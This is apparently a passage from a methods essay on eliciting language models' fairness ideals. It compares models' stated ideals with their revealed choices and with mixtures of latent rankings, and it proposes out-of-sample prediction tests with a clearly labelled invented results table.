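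The most direct precedent for comparing a model's stated ideal with its choices comes from medicine. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely a patient was to have a disease and, separately, what they would diagnose. If missing a disease is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, and the model can't defer the decision, it should diagnose the disease whenever the probability exceeds 1/(1 + *k*), which is 20 percent when *k* = 4. A model that states *k* = 4 but diagnoses the disease only above 50 percent acts as if *k* were 1.

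The models could also defer, so Yamin and colleagues estimated a cost for deferring too. All the models they tested, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, struggled to describe the costs that best explained their own decisions. A researcher can run the same check on fairness by comparing the share a model states a better performer should receive with the share it gives.

### One ranking or several

A model's choices may also be hard to predict because it doesn't follow a single rule. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items two at a time in each of four tasks. The models chose the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and which person to sacrifice to a runaway car. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive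 rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Random errors could produce an occasional circle like this even if the model had one underlying ranking. But in nearly every combination of model and task, the answers were more inconsistent than a single noisy ranking could explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. They then assumed that each answer came from one of up to five rankings, which usually predicted comparisons they had set aside at least as well as a single ranking did. For the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for human answers.

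These rankings could correspond to fairness ideals, much as economists estimate a mixture of ideals in a population. Suppose that a model chooses between two divisions at a time after a performance contest. In 20 percent of draws it applies the egalitarian ideal, in 40 percent a meritocratic ideal that favours (4,2), and in 40 percent the libertarian ideal. If each ideal favours the division closest to its own, the results are:

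| Choice | Ideals that favour the first division | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|
| (4,2) or (3,3) | Meritocratic, libertarian | 80% |
| (3,3) or (6,0) | Egalitarian, meritocratic | 60% |
| (4,2) or (6,0) | Egalitarian, meritocratic | 60% |

The majority choices rank (4,2) first, (3,3) second and (6,0) last. If the model had only this ranking, with the same random noise affecting every division, (4,2) should beat (6,0) at least as often as it beats (3,3). Instead, it beats (6,0) 60 percent of the time and (3,3) 80 percent of the time. With 200 draws per pair, that difference is more than four standard errors. Pairwise choices could therefore expose a mixture that is hard to detect when the model just picks a division.

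However, several rankings from one model don't necessarily reflect several values. Four of the seven models' answers took more than one ranking to describe even for city populations, where there is a correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the most common one, a difference Chawla and colleagues attribute to confusion about particular cities. They also acknowledge that correlated errors could look like several rankings and that they have no independent confirmation of the rankings they found. In the fairness example, a model that sometimes misreads who won the contest could appear to switch ideals.

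The number of rankings also depended on the task. Gemma 4 31B needed one ranking for the car dilemmas and about three for the jokes. The overall rankings of two related models, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B, had a correlation of only 0.06 in the car dilemmas, so a fairness type measured in one version may not apply to the next.

If a model mixes ideals, the stable trait would be how often it applies each one. A model that applies a meritocratic ideal in 60 percent of draws in the spectator task should apply it about as often when it divides something else.

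### Predicting a model's choices in new cases

To test whether a type is a lasting disposition, a researcher can classify a model on the spectator task and use the result to predict how it divides money in other cases. The prediction succeeds if it is more accurate than two simpler ones:

- **The always-equal rule** predicts an equal split every time. Many models will probably split windfalls equally, so a fairness type needs to do better than this to be informative.
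- **The model's stated ideal** is what it answers when asked, in a separate conversation, how money should be divided after luck and after performance. If this predicts its choices just as well, there is little reason to run the experiment.

Three new cases could be:

| Case | Luck version | Performance version |
|---|---|---|
| A 600-dollar team bonus goes to one of two colleagues | A random draw picked her | She completed more of the work |
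| A 240-dollar quiz prize goes to one of two finalists | A coin toss picked him | He answered more questions correctly |
| A 120-dollar refund for a cancelled course goes to one of two friends who each paid half | The payment system picked her at random | She spent several evenings pursuing the claim |

The model decides how much each person ends up with. The refund case is deliberately difficult because both friends paid for the course. A model that respects ownership might split the refund equally even if it does not redistribute lottery winnings.

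The researcher should write down all the predictions before running the new cases. Suppose that, in the spectator task, the model gives the initial winner 50 percent after a lottery and 67 percent after a contest. When asked, it states that windfalls should be shared equally and that a better performer should get 80 percent. The table shows invented results for the share that goes to the person who initially received the money:

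| Case | Actual share | Prediction from type | Always equal | Stated ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus, luck | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Bonus, performance | 70% | 67% | 50% | 80% |
| Prize, luck | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Prize, performance | 85% | 67% | 50% | 80% |
| Refund, luck | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Refund, performance | 55% | 67% | 50% | 80% |
| **Average error** | | **7.2 points** | **11.7 points** | **8.3 points** |

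The type predicts best overall, but the stated ideal is closer for the prize and the always-equal rule is closer for the refund. The type's advantage over the stated ideal is only 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 3.9 across the three cases. If other cases varied as much, the researcher would need roughly 135 of them to establish an advantage that small. As with wordings, more draws from the same three cases wouldn't help.

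The prediction should use the type together with the cause of the gap, not the model's average implemented inequality. A strong meritocrat implements an inequality of 0 after a lottery and 1 after a contest, and averaging the two hides the effect of the cause. In the American data from Harrs and Sterba, implemented inequality explained 1.9 percent of the variation in support for redistribution, less than half as much as type did.

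An egalitarian model can't pass this test, because its type and the always-equal rule make the same predictions. It may still have a stable disposition, which the researcher can look for by including cases where most other models give more to the better performer and checking whether this model still splits equally.

Half of the new cases should ask for the amounts in an ordinary email or spreadsheet, because offering a list of divisions can change a model's choice. If a type predicts the model's choices from lists but not in emails or spreadsheets, it is probably a response to the format. If the prediction errors depend instead on the setting, as with the prize and the refund above, the model may apply different ideals to different kinds of money.

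Researchers should give people the same cases, because no one knows how accurately a human spectator's type would predict how that person divides a bonus or a refund. The survey data suggest that it would predict these choices less well than a very similar choice, which it predicts almost perfectly, but better than political opinions, where it explains 4 percent of the variation. Without human results for comparison, a researcher might call a model's type unstable even though it predicts the model's choices in other cases as well as a person's type does.
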